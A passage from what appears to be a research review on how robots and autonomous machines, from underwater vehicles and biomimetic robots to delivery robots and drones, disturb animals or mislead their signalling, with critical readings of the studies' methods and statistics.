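louder to the whale. Seawater also absorbs about 8 dB per kilometre at 38 kilohertz and 40 dB per kilometre at 120. Over the 550 metres saved, this adds about 4 dB at the lower frequency and 22 dB at the higher one. With equally powerful sounders, the whale would therefore receive about 11 dB more from the AUV at 38 kilohertz and 29 dB more at 120. An operator could offset some of this by turning the sounder down, since the AUV is also closer to the squid it is measuring.

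The power of the AUV's sounder is unclear. Benoit-Bird and colleagues report a level below 180 dB, compared with 224 dB in the pilot whale experiment. Yet in earlier tests they ran the 38-kilohertz sounder at 1,000 watts, half the power used with the pilot whales, which should lower the level by only about 3 dB. The published level is hard to explain unless they used much less power for the surveys.

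Other parts of the ship results may not transfer to AUVs. An AUV doesn't have a ship's engine noise, so whales may hear its pings without warning. This AUV also moved more slowly, at 1.8 metres per second compared with roughly 5 for the ship in the Atlantic. A 7-degree beam from the AUV would be about 55 metres wide at the whale's depth, compared with 120 metres from the surface, so fewer whales would be in it at any moment. But whales can also hear sound that leaks sideways or bounces off the seabed. Cholewiak and colleagues report that a recorder 800 metres down picked up their ship's pings from at least 1.3 kilometres away.

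An AUV's modem may be as much of a problem as its echosounder. Cholewiak and colleagues cite a Pacific fishery where net pingers operating at 10 to 12 kilohertz and only 135 dB eliminated accidental catches of beaked whales. SeaBED's modem and tracking pings were at about the same frequency, and they would continue even if the echosounder were switched off near whales.

Benoit-Bird and colleagues also sent their AUV into layers of water where Risso's dolphins feed, and their sounders detected many dolphins. This shows that some dolphins tolerate working sonar in their feeding area. But the researchers were studying prey and did not collect comparison data with the sonar off, so they can't say how many dolphins left or fell silent.

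### Fish hiding from a vehicle on a reef

Two trials in the US Virgin Islands tested how reef fish respond to a whole vehicle. In the first, reported in *Measuring and Minimizing Disturbance of Marine Animals to Underwater Vehicles*, Cai, Jezequel and colleagues (2025) drove CUREE, a vehicle with six thrusters, over coral heads where fish shelter. Fixed cameras recorded how far the fish stayed from the coral. The team made nearly 200 passes and analysed 46 from three sites, excluding many because of murky water, poor light or too few fish.

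At all three sites, fish were closer to the coral when the vehicle was overhead than when it hovered about 4 metres away. The published p-values, as low as 5 × 10⁻⁷⁰ at one site, probably exaggerate the certainty, because fish in the same picture are not independent observations.

The researchers described hiding with a logistic curve. Let C be the fish's average distance from the coral when undisturbed, H their average distance when hiding, and x the distance to the vehicle. The expected distance from the coral is then

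f(x) = H + (C − H) / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))).

When the vehicle is far away, f(x) is close to C. At x₀ the fish have moved halfway towards their hiding distance, and k sets how sharply they react. The curve has no exact point at which flight begins, so the researchers choose a fraction α, such as 0.95, and define the flight initiation distance as the point where f(x) has fallen to αC. Solving for x gives

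x = x₀ − (1/k) ln[(1 − α)C / (αC − H)].

Suppose that fish normally stay 100 centimetres from the coral and move to 60 when hiding, with x₀ at 2 metres and k equal to 1 per metre. The flight initiation distance is 3.9 metres with α at 0.95 and 3.1 metres with α at 0.9. If the fish moved only to 90 centimetres, the flight initiation distance would be 2 metres with α at 0.95 and the same x₀ and k. A short flight initiation distance can therefore mean a weak reaction as well as a late one. The formula has no solution if the fish's average distance from the coral never falls to αC.

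The cameras could not measure the vehicle's distance precisely, so the researchers measured the fish's response in time. They estimated that fish began hiding 13 seconds before the vehicle passed overhead on low passes and 16 seconds before on high ones. The fish may have seen the higher vehicle sooner, although they moved less in response to it. The 16-second figure is uncertain because the researchers marked the fish's positions only within 15 seconds of a pass and in a control picture a minute afterwards. Converting either figure into a safe distance would require knowing the vehicle's speed, which was hard to keep constant because people mostly steered it by hand.

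At the site with the strongest reaction, fish stayed closest to the coral when the vehicle passed less than 1.6 metres above it. Between 1.6 and 4.5 metres, height made little difference. Keeping the vehicle at least 1.6 metres above the coral may therefore reduce hiding, but even the highest passes had some effect.

### A robot turtle, a thruster vehicle and divers

*Characterizing Wildlife Response to Biomimetic and Conventional Underwater Vehicles* (Pham, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the second trial, which compared CUREE with a robot shaped like a sea turtle that swims with silicone flippers. The researchers hoped fish would react less to a robot that resembled a harmless animal. Earlier tests of this idea took place in tanks and fish farms rather than in the wild.

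The researchers counted the fish on camera in the middle of each pass and subtracted the average count from its beginning and end. They also measured spatial entropy, which is higher when fish are spread more evenly across the picture.

| | Turtle robot | Thruster vehicle | Divers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 17 | 18 | 4 |
| Change in number of fish in view | −2.6 | −3.1 | −9.8 |
| Change as a share of typical numbers | About −20% | About −25% | About −35% |
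| Change in spatial entropy | −0.19 | −0.46 | −0.85 |

All three disturbed the fish. The difference between the robots' effects on fish numbers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). Judging from the published intervals, the thruster vehicle could have scared away anywhere from about one fewer to two more fish per pass than the turtle robot.

The researchers compared the robots on six measures, which raised the chance of a false positive. After they corrected for this, none of the differences was significant. Spatial entropy showed the largest difference, but the correction raised its p-value from 0.037 to 0.22.

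The fall in entropy is also weak evidence that the fish bunched together, because entropy tends to fall when fewer fish are in view. If 12 fish each occupy a separate square of the grid used for the calculation and three leave, entropy falls by ln(12/9), or about 0.29, even if the others don't move. Departures alone could explain the whole change for the turtle robot and much of it for the thruster vehicle.

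The comparison has several other weaknesses:

- The turtle robot made all its passes before the thruster vehicle started, so changes during the day could look like differences between the robots.
- People steered both robots by remote control, and strong currents pushed the turtle robot off course. The researchers suspect that its untidy passes increased the disturbance.
- The divers swam on the previous day, when there were about twice as many fish. That explains much of their larger effect on fish numbers, and four passes are too few to settle the rest.
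- The software that counted fish missed many of the smallest ones, which may be the most likely to hide.

Both reef trials also used a baseline with a vehicle still nearby, so they may underestimate the disturbance a vehicle causes.

In the middle of a pass, the thruster vehicle raised the sound recorded by the cameras' microphones about 9 dB above the level with no robot, while the turtle robot raised it by only about 1 dB. Fish still left when the turtle robot came, so the sight or movement of a vehicle may be enough to disturb them. However, the microphones were uncalibrated, and the rhythm of the flippers may matter more to fish than overall loudness. The robot was also black, and Pham and colleagues think it may have looked like a predator's shadow.

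### Recording calls around a vehicle

The two reef trials measured where fish were and how they grouped, but not their calls. These measurements don't show whether communication was disrupted, because a fish hiding in coral may still call, and one that stays in the open may be unable to hear its neighbours. No published trial appears to have recorded fish calls before, during and after an underwater robot passed.

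The closest evidence comes from ships and boats, and it is mixed. Ladich describes brown meagre that called more after repeated boat passes, while large vessels seemed to briefly reduce calling in Atlantic croaker. Oyster toadfish called less in a river with heavy boat traffic than in a quieter one, but the two rivers may have differed in other ways. Cholewiak and colleagues cite a study in which humpback whales sang less while a fisheries sonar was operating more than 200 kilometres away. This is more direct evidence of disrupted communication than a change in echolocation, because song is a signal. But that sonar used low frequencies, which travel much farther than an AUV's 38-kilohertz pings.

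*Impacts of vessel noise on Red Drum (Sciaenops ocellatus) spawning choruses* describes a study design that would also suit tests of underwater robots. Researchers in Florida recorded red drum, a fish that calls in groups when spawning, for two hours around twilight over two spawning seasons. They examined calling during and after vessel noise, and tested whether the fish compensated for the noise, were disturbed by it or called as usual. They also accounted for water temperature and moon phase, which might affect calling.

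A robot trial would also need to account for noise masking animal sounds in the recordings. *Passive Acoustic Monitoring of Noisy Coral Reefs* shows that vessel noise hid a fish chorus until software removed the noise. A team could measure this masking by playing sounds from an underwater speaker, as the Quebec researchers did in air for bats. To test whether the robot disrupts communication itself, the team would also have to play a courtship call while the robot passes and see whether females still approach the speaker.

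## Robots built to pass as animals

Field trials rarely show whether an animal is reacting to a machine's sound, shape or movement. Biologists can test these features separately with biomimetic robots. These experiments show how much of an animal a machine has to copy before other animals respond to it as one. This helps in judging whether a field robot could mislead animals by accident, although the experiments don't measure the effects of ordinary machines.

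### Repeating a signal and changing one feature

Live animals are awkward to use as experimental stimuli because they never give exactly the same display twice and they change their behaviour when the animal being tested reacts. A robot can repeat a display precisely, and an experimenter can change its colour or speed without changing anything else. Biologists have long used motionless dummies as stimuli, but Romano, Benelli and colleagues (2017) note in *Multiple cues produced by a robotic fish modulate aggressive behaviour* that dummies often get only weak or partial responses. A robot can move and give several signals at once.

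*The creation of phenomena in interactive biorobotics* (Datteri, 2021) describes an experiment with a robotic starling. When the robot turned its gaze to an empty container, a real starling nearby tended to look there too. Datteri distinguishes the conclusion that starlings follow this robot's gaze from the conclusion that they follow each other's gaze, which also requires assuming that they treat the robot like a starling. Biologists usually want the second conclusion, but the first is enough for judging the effects of machines.

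Some of these robots are open-loop and follow a fixed programme whatever the animals do. Others are closed-loop and sense the animals and respond to them. Trials with an open-loop robot are easy to compare because every animal gets the same stimulus. A closed-loop robot behaves more like a real companion or rival, but each trial is different.

### What counts as acceptance

Researchers often report that animals "accepted" a robot. Chen, Mielke and colleagues (2026), in *A Soft Robotic Interface for Chick-Robot Affective Interactions*, define acceptance as how far an animal perceives a robot as socially relevant, unthreatening and potentially attractive. Nobody can observe that perception directly, so they used the time chicks spent on soft, fur-covered devices as a proxy. They put newly hatched chicks one at a time into a 90 by 60 centimetre box for 30 minutes. If the devices cover 7% of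 the floor, a chick wandering at random should spend about 7% of its time on them.

| Devices in the box | Chicks analysed | Time on the devices | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plain | 10 | 12% | 7% |
| Two, one with a face-like plate | 10 | 53% | 7% |
| Four with plates, two of them heated | 20 | 68% | 15% |
| Two upright with plates, one heated | 14 | 25% | 2% |

The result for the plain devices was not significantly different from chance. The plate that made the difference was orange plastic with three square holes arranged like two eyes and a mouth. Chicks also preferred the heated devices (about 33°C) to the unheated ones. The devices could swell and sink as if breathing, but this neither attracted nor repelled the chicks.

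The researchers compared a device that had a plate with one that had none, so the chicks may have been attracted to a large orange object rather than to the face-like arrangement of its holes. A plate with the same holes arranged differently would have tested this.

Time on a device also doesn't show whether a chick is seeking company or warmth, because a chick resting on a heating pad may be treating it as a warm floor. These chicks were also easy to attract. They were less than a day old and had never seen another bird, and chicks that young quickly become attached to artificial objects.

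The researchers also left out six chicks that never approached a device. Four were in the test with plain devices, which had 14 usable recordings. Counting those four as zeros would lower the average from 12% to about 8%, almost exactly what chance predicts. Leaving them out makes sense for comparing one feature with another, but it hides some of the failures that matter most for judging whether animals accept a machine at all.

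### Scented robots among cockroaches

American cockroaches rest in groups, preferably somewhere dark. In *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices* (2007), Halloy, Sempo and colleagues tested whether a few robots could change where a group settled. They ran three-hour trials in a circular arena 1 metre across with two shelters, each large enough for the whole group.

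The cockroaches choose a shelter without a leader. They wander in at random, and each one stays longer if others are already there. In the researchers' model, a cockroach leaves a shelter at the rate

Q = θ / (1 + ρ[(x + βr)/S]²),

where x and r are the numbers of cockroaches and robots inside, and S is the number of cockroaches the shelter can hold, about 30. θ is higher for a lighter shelter, and ρ sets how strongly company makes a cockroach stay. β is the number of cockroaches that one robot counts as.

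A lone cockroach left the lighter shelter after about 15 seconds on average, while one in a group of five stayed for about four minutes. If each robot counts as one cockroach, as the researchers assumed, four robots in a shelter would keep a newcomer there for about four minutes, and the newcomer would then help keep the next arrival there.

The robots were wheeled machines that didn't look like cockroaches. They measured about 3 by 4 centimetres and took up twice the area of an insect. Researchers disguised them by wrapping them in filter paper soaked in waxy compounds from the bodies of male cockroaches, at the same concentration that a live cockroach carries. On average, cockroaches touched each other for 9.5 seconds per encounter, a scented robot for 7.5 seconds and an unscented one for 2.5. In another test, the researchers put a motionless scented robot under one of two shelters and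 an unscented one under the other. In more than two-thirds of the 24 trials, at least 80% of the cockroaches ended up with the scented robot.

In the main experiment, the researchers made one shelter slightly darker than the other (75 lux compared with 100) and programmed the robots to prefer the lighter one. They ran 30 trials with 16 cockroaches and another 30 with 12 cockroaches and four robots. Without robots, the group made a clear choice in 22 trials and chose the lighter shelter in 27% of those. With robots, it chose the lighter shelter 61% of the time.

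In the other 39%, the cockroaches drew the robots into the darker shelter because the robots, like the cockroaches, stayed longer where they detected others. The cockroaches couldn't have drawn away an open-loop robot parked under the lighter shelter.

About three-quarters of the mixed trials ended in a choice, so 61% probably means 14 trials out of 23. If so, the robots raised the lighter shelter's share of choices by 34 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 61 points. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The robots also had only a mild preference to overcome, since the two shelters differed by just 25 lux.

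A single robot seems to have had less influence than a real cockroach. In the lighter shelter, a cockroach stayed for an average of 15 seconds alone, 24 with another cockroach and 17 or 18 with a robot. By this measure, the robot had only about a quarter of a cockroach's effect, although the researchers describe the times with a robot and with another cockroach as close. A robot could still change the outcome because the group amplified its effect.

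The robots may also have made groups more likely to settle on one shelter, although the paper presents the collective behaviour as the same with or without them. When both shelters were equally dark and the robots shared the insects' preference for darkness, 28 of 30 mixed groups settled on one shelter, compared with 20 of 30 groups of cockroaches alone.

### A zebrafish robot that follows and leads

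Scent got the robots accepted by the cockroaches. In *Bidirectional interactions facilitate the integration of a robot into a shoal*, Papaspyros, Bonnet and colleagues (2019) kept the robot's disguise the same and changed only its behaviour. The robot drove beneath a tank and used magnets to pull a soft, 4.5-centimetre imitation zebrafish through the water above. The fish swam in a ring-shaped corridor 10 centimetres wide, so they could go only clockwise or anticlockwise.

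The researchers tested three sets of rules. The "follower" always headed for the densest part of the shoal. The "despot" swam clockwise throughout and ignored the fish, which makes it the only open-loop robot of the three. The last robot alternated between following and leading. Four times a second, it worked out which way its neighbours were heading, giving more weight to closer ones, and then either went along with them or turned the other way. With m fish ahead of it or level with it, and at least one fish within range, its chance of going along was

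P = 0.95 (1 − (m + 1)^(−4)).

With one fish ahead, P is 0.89, and with two it is 0.94. If all the nearby fish are behind the robot, P is zero, so the robot turns back towards them. Real zebrafish also tend to turn round when few or no others are in front of them.

Each robot swam with five zebrafish in ten runs of 30 minutes. Another ten runs used six zebrafish and no robot.

| | No robot | Follower | Despot | Follow-and-lead |
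|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group U-turns per minute | 12.4 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| Average angle between group members around the ring | 35° | 65° | 59° | 51° |
| Runs in which the robot was best at starting U-turns | – | 2 of 10 | – | 7 of 10 |

By chance, each of the six group members would rank first in one or two runs out of ten. The follower did no better than that, but the follow-and-lead robot clearly did. The despot never turned, but it still had some influence, since the shoal swam clockwise about 65% of the time. All three robots used the same imitation fish, so the differences between them must come from how they moved and when they turned.

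Even the best robot was only partly integrated. Its groups were more spread out than groups of real fish, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p ≈ 0.07). The paper describes this robot's groups as significantly tighter than those with the other two robots, but the reported p-values of 0.22 and 0.53 don't support that. The researchers also had only 60 fish for 210 places, so each fish took part three or four times on average, and many had met a robot before.

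The follower produced the result most relevant to ordinary machines. Papaspyros and colleagues calculated transfer entropy, which measures how much one individual's direction helps predict another's next direction. Transfer entropy among the living fish was significantly lower with the follower than without a robot, but about the same with the follow-and-lead robot as without one. Transfer entropy can't establish cause, and a fish's heading is probably a cue rather than a signal. But the result suggests that a robot can weaken the flow of information between animals just by following them.

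Many field robots are closed-loop in a limited sense, because they stop or swerve when something gets in the way. An animal that approaches one changes the robot's behaviour and may respond to that change, even though nobody designed the robot to interact with animals.

### Warm units and a dancing robot for honeybees

Honeybee experiments have used stimuli ranging from simple heat to one of the most elaborate signals known in insects. *A robotic system for researching social integration in honeybees* (Griparić, Haus and colleagues, 2017) describes an arena with nine fixed units, each less than 2 centimetres wide, that could sense nearby bees and heat the floor. The bees were at most 30 hours old. At that age they can't fly or produce their own heat, and they prefer a temperature of about 36°C.

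The units formed a closed loop with the bees. Whichever unit detected the most bees warmed to 36°C, and units farther away stayed cooler, so a small chance gathering could grow into a large one. In a run with 100 bees, most ended up around one unit. In a run with 50 bees, the researchers switched off the unit with the most bees after ten minutes. The bees dispersed and later gathered around its neighbour.

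The paper describes only these two runs in detail. It gives no success rate and no comparison with an arena where the units stayed cold. The units attracted the bees with warmth, which young bees seek whatever its source, so the bees may not have mistaken the units for other bees.

A returning honeybee uses the waggle dance to tell others where to find food. She runs forward while shaking her body from side to side, circles back and repeats the run. A longer run means the food is farther away, and the run's angle from vertical on the comb shows the food's direction relative to the sun.

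*Dancing Honey bee Robot Elicits Dance-Following and Recruits Foragers* (Landgraf, Bierbach and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that performed this dance inside a hive of 3,000 to 4,000 bees. The robot moved a bee-sized replica made of sponge wrapped in plastic, which had a vibrating wing and gave out drops of sugar water. The researchers stored the replicas near bees beforehand to give them the hive's smell, and adjusted the angle of the dance every five minutes as the sun moved.

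On eight of the 13 days, bees followed the robot for at least three runs, 80 times in all. They stayed with it for 7.2 runs on average, compared with 5.5 for a live dancer. They may have stayed longer because they had little competition, since live dancers often have many followers at once and the robot had more than one only twice. Some bees climbed on the robot and held on to it, which the researchers interpreted as aversion.

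Following a dance doesn't prove that a bee understood it. To test that, the researchers fitted departing bees with tiny radar tags, but they managed to track only four bees:

- One bee knew only feeder A. After following 31 runs that pointed to feeder B, she flew to B first and then to A.
- Another knew only feeder B and followed 47 runs pointing to a place where there had never been a feeder. She set off between the two and then veered towards B.
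- A third knew both feeders. Before she had followed the robot closely she flew to B while it was pointing to A. Later she followed it more closely and flew first to the feeder it indicated on both of her next two trips.
- The fourth showed little interest in the dance and flew to the feeder she already knew each time.

Landgraf and colleagues call the numbers anecdotal but conclude that the robot passed on directions. The first bee is the best evidence because she flew to a place she had no previous reason to visit. The third bee is weaker evidence because she had fed at both places before.

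The feeders were empty during the tests, so any bee that acted on the robot's dance made a wasted trip. The robot clearly misled these bees, but getting it to do so took a great deal of work. The researchers based its movements on a large set of recorded dances, and bees still ignored it on five of the 13 days.

The experiment doesn't show which feature the bees relied on, because the robot always offered movement, wing vibration, scent and sugar together. Michelsen and colleagues did vary parts of the dance with an earlier mechanical bee. Datteri reports that different dances sent bees to different places. Landgraf and colleagues object that nobody filmed bees following that model, and that scent at the test sites could have guided the bees.

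### Rivals, mates and predators

Male Siamese fighting fish threaten each other by spreading their fins and flaring their gill covers, which often exposes bright red membranes. If neither backs down, they beat their tails at each other and bite. Romano and colleagues built an open-loop robotic rival, a blue silicone fish with its fins spread and two red lights near the gills. It could twist through 25 degrees once every five seconds.

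They tested 15 males for 25 minutes in each of nine situations, at least a week apart. In four, the male faced the fish-shaped robot, which was either still or twisting, with its lights on or off. Four more used a cylinder made of the same blue silicone, with the same lights and movements. In the last, the male faced a real rival behind a clear partition.

The robot needed a fish shape to provoke attacks. Males inspected the cylinder but hardly flared their gills at it and never attacked it, even when it was twisting with its red lights on. The motionless fish shape was enough to make them spread their fins. Adding lights and movement to the fish shape made them flare their gills for as long as they did at a real rival, and bite slightly more often. The biting comparison favours the robot, because the partition kept the males from reaching the real fish.

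The cylinder was also shorter than the robot, at 30 millimetres compared with 80, so size may have contributed. On the other hand, the robot fish had no realistic eyes, and its blue didn't quite match that of the live males.

Courtship robots can test how a female compares several males at once. Female fiddler crabs judge males partly by the size of their one large claw and by how fast they wave it. Datteri describes an experiment in which the biologist Reaney showed a female several robotic males that differed in these two features. Suppose robot A has the larger claw, robot B waves faster, and the two are equally attractive overall. Reaney's design adds a robot C that is worse than A in both features but worse than B in only one. Adding C should make A look better if the female compares the males with each other, but should make no difference if she judges each one separately.

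If female crabs do compare males, a machine that resembles a poor male could also change which real male a female chooses, even if she never approaches the machine. An observer who records only approaches to the machine would miss that effect.

Robotic lizards have also worked outside the laboratory. In a Puerto Rican forest, the biologists Terry Ord and Judy Stamps showed wild *Anolis* lizards a robot whose display sometimes began with rapid push-ups. These helped the lizards notice the display when it was hard to see. A burst of fast movement, much like the tail-flicks that open the *Amphibolurus* display, caught their attention. A machine that moves suddenly might therefore do the same, even if it doesn't look like a lizard and isn't taken for a rival.

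Robotic predators imitate a cue rather than a signal. In *Ecology of fear in highly invasive fish revealed by robots*, Polverino and colleagues briefly exposed mosquitofish, an invasive species that harms native tadpoles, to a closed-loop robot that was modelled on one of their predators and chased them. The exposures changed the mosquitofish's activity and feeding for weeks afterwards, and the fish lost weight and became less fertile.

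This result matters for field machines because most trials stop measuring when the robot leaves. It is evidence of lasting harm from fear, not of disrupted signalling. The robot both looked like a predator and gave chase, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The researchers did not expect it to affect the tadpoles, which rely less on vision, did not evolve alongside that predator and were not being chased. A machine that frightens one species may therefore have no effect on another in the same pond.

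### Could an ordinary machine do this by accident?

In several of these experiments, the animals responded to a crude imitation. The cockroaches responded to a scented box on wheels, and the fighting fish to a silicone outline without proper eyes. If an animal checks only one or two features before responding, a field robot that happens to have those features could mislead it.

Control robots that lack the key feature are a useful check on this argument because they are the closest thing in these experiments to ordinary machines.

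| Control | What it shared with the successful version | What it lacked | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscented robot with cockroaches | Size, speed and movement | Scent | Brief contacts only |
| Cylinder with fighting fish | Colour, material, red lights and twisting | Fish shape | Inspection, but no attacks |
| Plain device with chicks | Soft surface and "breathing" | Plate and warmth | About the same as chance |

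All three controls failed to produce the social response, although each shared several features with a version that worked. The researchers had deliberately removed the feature they thought mattered most, so failure was likely. A few features can be enough if they are the right ones, but an ordinary delivery robot would have even less in common with a cockroach or a fighting fish than these controls did.

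A robot that fails to pass as an animal can still disrupt animal behavior. Halloy and colleagues report that a moving, unscented robot kept cockroaches from forming any groups.

The more specific the features an animal responds to, the less likely a machine is to have them by accident. The scent that worked on the cockroaches is a blend of more than 20 compounds, which no motor or battery will give off by chance, and a machine is just as unlikely to perform a waggle dance. Warmth is far more common. The bees gathered at 36°C, which a motor housing or battery case could easily reach, though very young bees would rarely encounter such a machine outside a hive.

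The known cases of animals being misled by accident fit this pattern. The green monkeys were responding to something overhead, the glow-worms to coloured light and the mayflies to shiny surfaces, all features that ordinary machines can have. Accidental mimicry therefore seems most plausible for alarm responses and simple attraction to light or heat, and much less likely for signals that identify a species, an individual or the location of food.

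Most of the experiments also took place in simple surroundings. The zebrafish had two directions to choose from and the cockroaches had two shelters, so a small influence could change the outcome. A wild animal usually has more options, including leaving, and more things to attend to. The reef fish swam away from the turtle-shaped robot, which shows that copying a harmless animal doesn't guarantee acceptance in the wild.

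The researchers also tuned their robots extensively. Halloy and colleagues needed about 600 three-hour trials for the whole project, including 120 for the two main experiments. Papaspyros and colleagues adjusted many of their robots' settings by hand, and Romano and colleagues chose a twisting speed that had not alarmed the fish in earlier observations. Nobody tunes a delivery robot to appeal to animals or to avoid alarming them, so it is less likely to imitate an animal convincingly but could still cause alarm.

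Exposures were also short, from 25 minutes for a fighting fish to three hours for a cockroach. Animals that met the same robot every day might learn to ignore it, in which case these results overstate the risk. They might also continue to suffer harm that a short trial can't detect, as the mosquitofish did after the robot was gone.

Published studies probably make robots look more convincing to animals than they are, because a team whose robot is ignored is likely to redesign it before writing a paper and may never report the first version. *Beyond Bio-Inspired Robotics*, a review of research with groups of robots, lists problems with experiments that mix robots and animals, including inconsistent results and the difficulty of finding stimuli that trigger the intended response.

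There is also little evidence on how animals respond to many machines at once. *The hybrid bio-robotic swarm as a powerful tool for collective motion research* reports that joint studies by biologists and roboticists on animal groups are rare and typically use one robot or very few. In the cockroach model, once a few cockroaches are in a shelter, doubling the number of robots and insects inside cuts the rate at which each one leaves to roughly a quarter. Several machines that each have a weak effect could therefore keep a group in place when one machine could not, provided that the animals accept them as companions.

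## Surveys and reports of robots already in use

Delivery robots, self-driving cars and drones already meet animals every day, in more places than any experiment could cover, but hardly anyone measures how the animals respond. Most of what is known comes from videos, owners' recollections, experts' predictions and companies' statements, and almost all of it concerns visible disturbance rather than communication.

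### Papers, videos and forum posts

The broadest collection of this material is *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* by Tran, Parker and colleagues at the University of Sydney (2025). They reviewed 45 papers, 39 YouTube videos and 11 Reddit discussions about animals and autonomous machines, and interviewed eight experts.

Only nine of the 45 papers were empirical. The other 36 brought animals into debates about ethics, policy or design, some only in passing. Five of the nine empirical studies concerned dogs, and three of those relied largely on what people said about the dogs. Two looked at wild animals' reactions to drones, and one observed delivery robots among pedestrians in Pittsburgh. The last tested 18 robotic lawnmowers on dead hedgehogs, and many failed to detect them.

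None of the nine was meant to study communication. Tran and colleagues write that transport networks impair animals' ability to communicate and attract mates, but their source for this is a book about cities, which they class as one of the 36 discussion works.

The team found little evidence partly because of where they looked. They searched Google Scholar and a library of computing research, and left out work on technology for wildlife conservation, including drones designed to monitor animals. Many of the drone trials described earlier therefore fall outside the review.

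In the videos, alligators, birds of prey, kangaroos, tigers and bears swatted at, chased or attacked drones, while lions and moose were more cautious. Most dogs that met delivery robots or robot dogs barked, backed away or froze, though a few watched calmly or lost interest. Tran and colleagues suggest that animals often see drones as intruders or threats to their territory. Some animals may instead mistake drones for prey, as an alligator might when it snaps at a low drone. That would be a case of misleading, but we can't tell from a video whether it happened.

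The team also counted which animals each collection mentioned:

| Animals | Mentions in papers | Mentions online |
|---|---|---|
| Pets and working dogs | 19 | 31 |
| Deer, moose and cows | 5 | 16 |
| Birds, mostly large ones | 3 | 12 |
| Large land predators | 1 | 5 |
| Alligators, crocodiles and sharks | 0 | 6 |
| Primates and other large mammals | 2 | 6 |
| Hedgehogs | 3 | 0 |

Tran and colleagues' list doesn't include frogs, bats or insects, although much of the experimental evidence on disrupted signals comes from them. The team points out that the list also lacks wombats and possums, which cars often hit in Australia, and that their English-language search found nothing on deployments in Asia. Their online searches named no animals except cats, dogs and deer, so they were less likely to turn up a video about frogs.

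The eight interviews provide expert opinion but no measurements. Five of the experts had worked directly with animals, and one of the eight later became a co-author. The experts agreed that it is still unclear how animals' responses to these machines will change with continued encounters.

### Dog owners and delivery robots

One of the nine empirical studies, *Exploring Dogs' Reactions when Encountering Delivery Robots in Urban Environment* (Väätäjä, Tapio and Häkkilä, 2023), gives a rate of negative reactions. It collected owners' answers about 212 dogs that had met robots during a grocery delivery pilot. Tran and colleagues report that 61% of the dogs behaved neutrally at the first encounter, 8% avoided the robot and 9% reacted aggressively. Zhang and Smith (2026) report in *Robot Navigation and Canine Welfare* that 17% of the dogs, or about 36, reacted negatively, which corresponds to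 the avoidant and aggressive dogs together.

Many of these dogs did not get used to the robots. Some owners started avoiding narrow pavements where the robots often appeared, so a brief encounter could have a lasting effect on where a dog was walked.

If the 212 dogs were a random sample, the true rate of negative reactions would probably lie between 12% and 22%. But this was an online survey, and owners whose dogs reacted badly may have been more likely to answer it. If they were twice as likely to respond as other owners, a true rate of 9% would produce the reported 17%.

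Owners can also miss signs of tension. A dog that stiffens for a second or stops panting may look calm to someone watching the robot. Owners also had to remember a first encounter, and later encounters may have changed that memory.

The survey provides even weaker evidence about causes. Väätäjä and colleagues suggested that the robots' straight paths and sudden changes of movement might have alarmed the dogs. One owner described a dog that approached a stationary robot to investigate, then became frightened and aggressive when the robot abruptly moved off. The explanation is plausible, but the survey could not test it, and Zhang and Smith's later trial of a curved path involved only one dog.

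The survey and the videos record what dogs did when they met a robot, including barking, which is a signal. They do not record whether other dogs heard the barking and responded to it, or whether the robot's noise or movement interfered with signals between dogs.

Reports about guide dogs conflict. Houser (2019), a journalist, described a pilot project in which guide dogs met delivery robots during ordinary outings and stayed calm. Starship Technologies, which makes the robots, ran the project with a guide dog charity. But in interviews that Tran and colleagues cite, people described guide dogs that hesitated or became disoriented near delivery robots, and stand-offs in which neither the dog nor the robot gave way. Starship had an interest in finding that dogs stayed calm, and the people interviewed may have remembered the bad encounters best. Guide dogs' reactions are also weak evidence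 of how pets would react, because trainers select and train guide dogs to stay calm in the street.

A machine can also cause problems by being too quiet. Handlers in another of the nine studies reported that their dogs struggle to judge the speed and distance of near-silent electric vehicles. Engine noise can mask calls, but it also alerts animals to an approaching vehicle.

### What 170 experts expect

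*A global horizon scan of the future impacts of robotics* by Goddard, Davies and colleagues (2021), a survey led from the University of Leeds, covers many questions, including whether robots will make cities louder or quieter for animals. In two rounds of questionnaires, 170 experts from 35 countries listed 32 opportunities and 38 challenges that robots could create for urban nature. In a third round, they scored each one for how likely, large, widespread and novel its effects would be. Two rounds of discussion then cut the list to 13 opportunities and 15 challenges.

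The scores are opinions about the future, and they varied with participants' backgrounds and countries. One proposed opportunity was that robots would let more sites grow wild, because human managers' taste in landscapes would no longer matter. Among experts without an environmental background, 76% gave this a positive score, compared with 38% of those with one. The risk that uniform management by robots would reduce biodiversity got a positive score from 44 of 64 participants in richer countries but from only one participant in poorer countries, where participants thought such robots were a long way off.

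The highest-scoring challenges concerned waste from lost robots and the quality of the data robots collect. This is weak evidence that masking matters less, because experts are unlikely to rank a problem highly when so few people have measured it.

In the University of Copenhagen's *How robotics will affect humanity and nature in the future*, Natalie Marie Gulsrud, who co-wrote the survey, says that if self-driving cars lead people to give up their own cars, traffic could become quieter and animals could hear each other from farther away. If self-driving cars add to the traffic instead, she says, noise could increase and drive more animals out of cities.

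The second effect could easily cancel the first. If every car became 3 dB quieter in the frequency band of a bird's song, other birds could hear the song from up to 41% farther away, according to the range formula, where traffic is the main source of noise. Doubling the number of cars would raise the noise by 3 dB and cancel that gain. Removing the engine helps mainly in slow traffic, because tyres make most of a car's noise at higher speeds.

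### A robot dog near wild gibbons

In October 2026, a robot with wheels on its four legs joined a biodiversity expedition in the Ailao Mountains of south-west China. Its maker, DEEP Robotics, said the robot helped researchers collect data with minimal disturbance to the environment. The company also said that the robot's small size and quiet operation helped it approach gibbons without disturbing them, and that researchers could record the animals leaping, feeding and calling (Zhang, 2026, *AI robot dog joins scientific expedition in Southwest China's Ailao Mountains*).

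None of the press reports on the expedition mentions a measured animal response. 孙 and 张 (2026), in *哀牢山迎来首位“机器人科考队员”*, identify the animal as the western black crested gibbon, which has China's highest level of legal protection, but their source is the company's public relations manager. 人民網's *ロボット犬調査隊員、哀牢山の密林で「冥界の花」ギンリョウソウモドキを撮影* (2026) is mostly about the terrain and the robot's footage of a rare plant. The reports don't give the robot's noise level, its distance from the gibbons or any comparison with days without the robot.

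The company may well be right that a small robot disturbs gibbons less than a group of people would. But a recording of calling gibbons shows only that some of them called. They might have called less than usual, or the calls might have been alarms.

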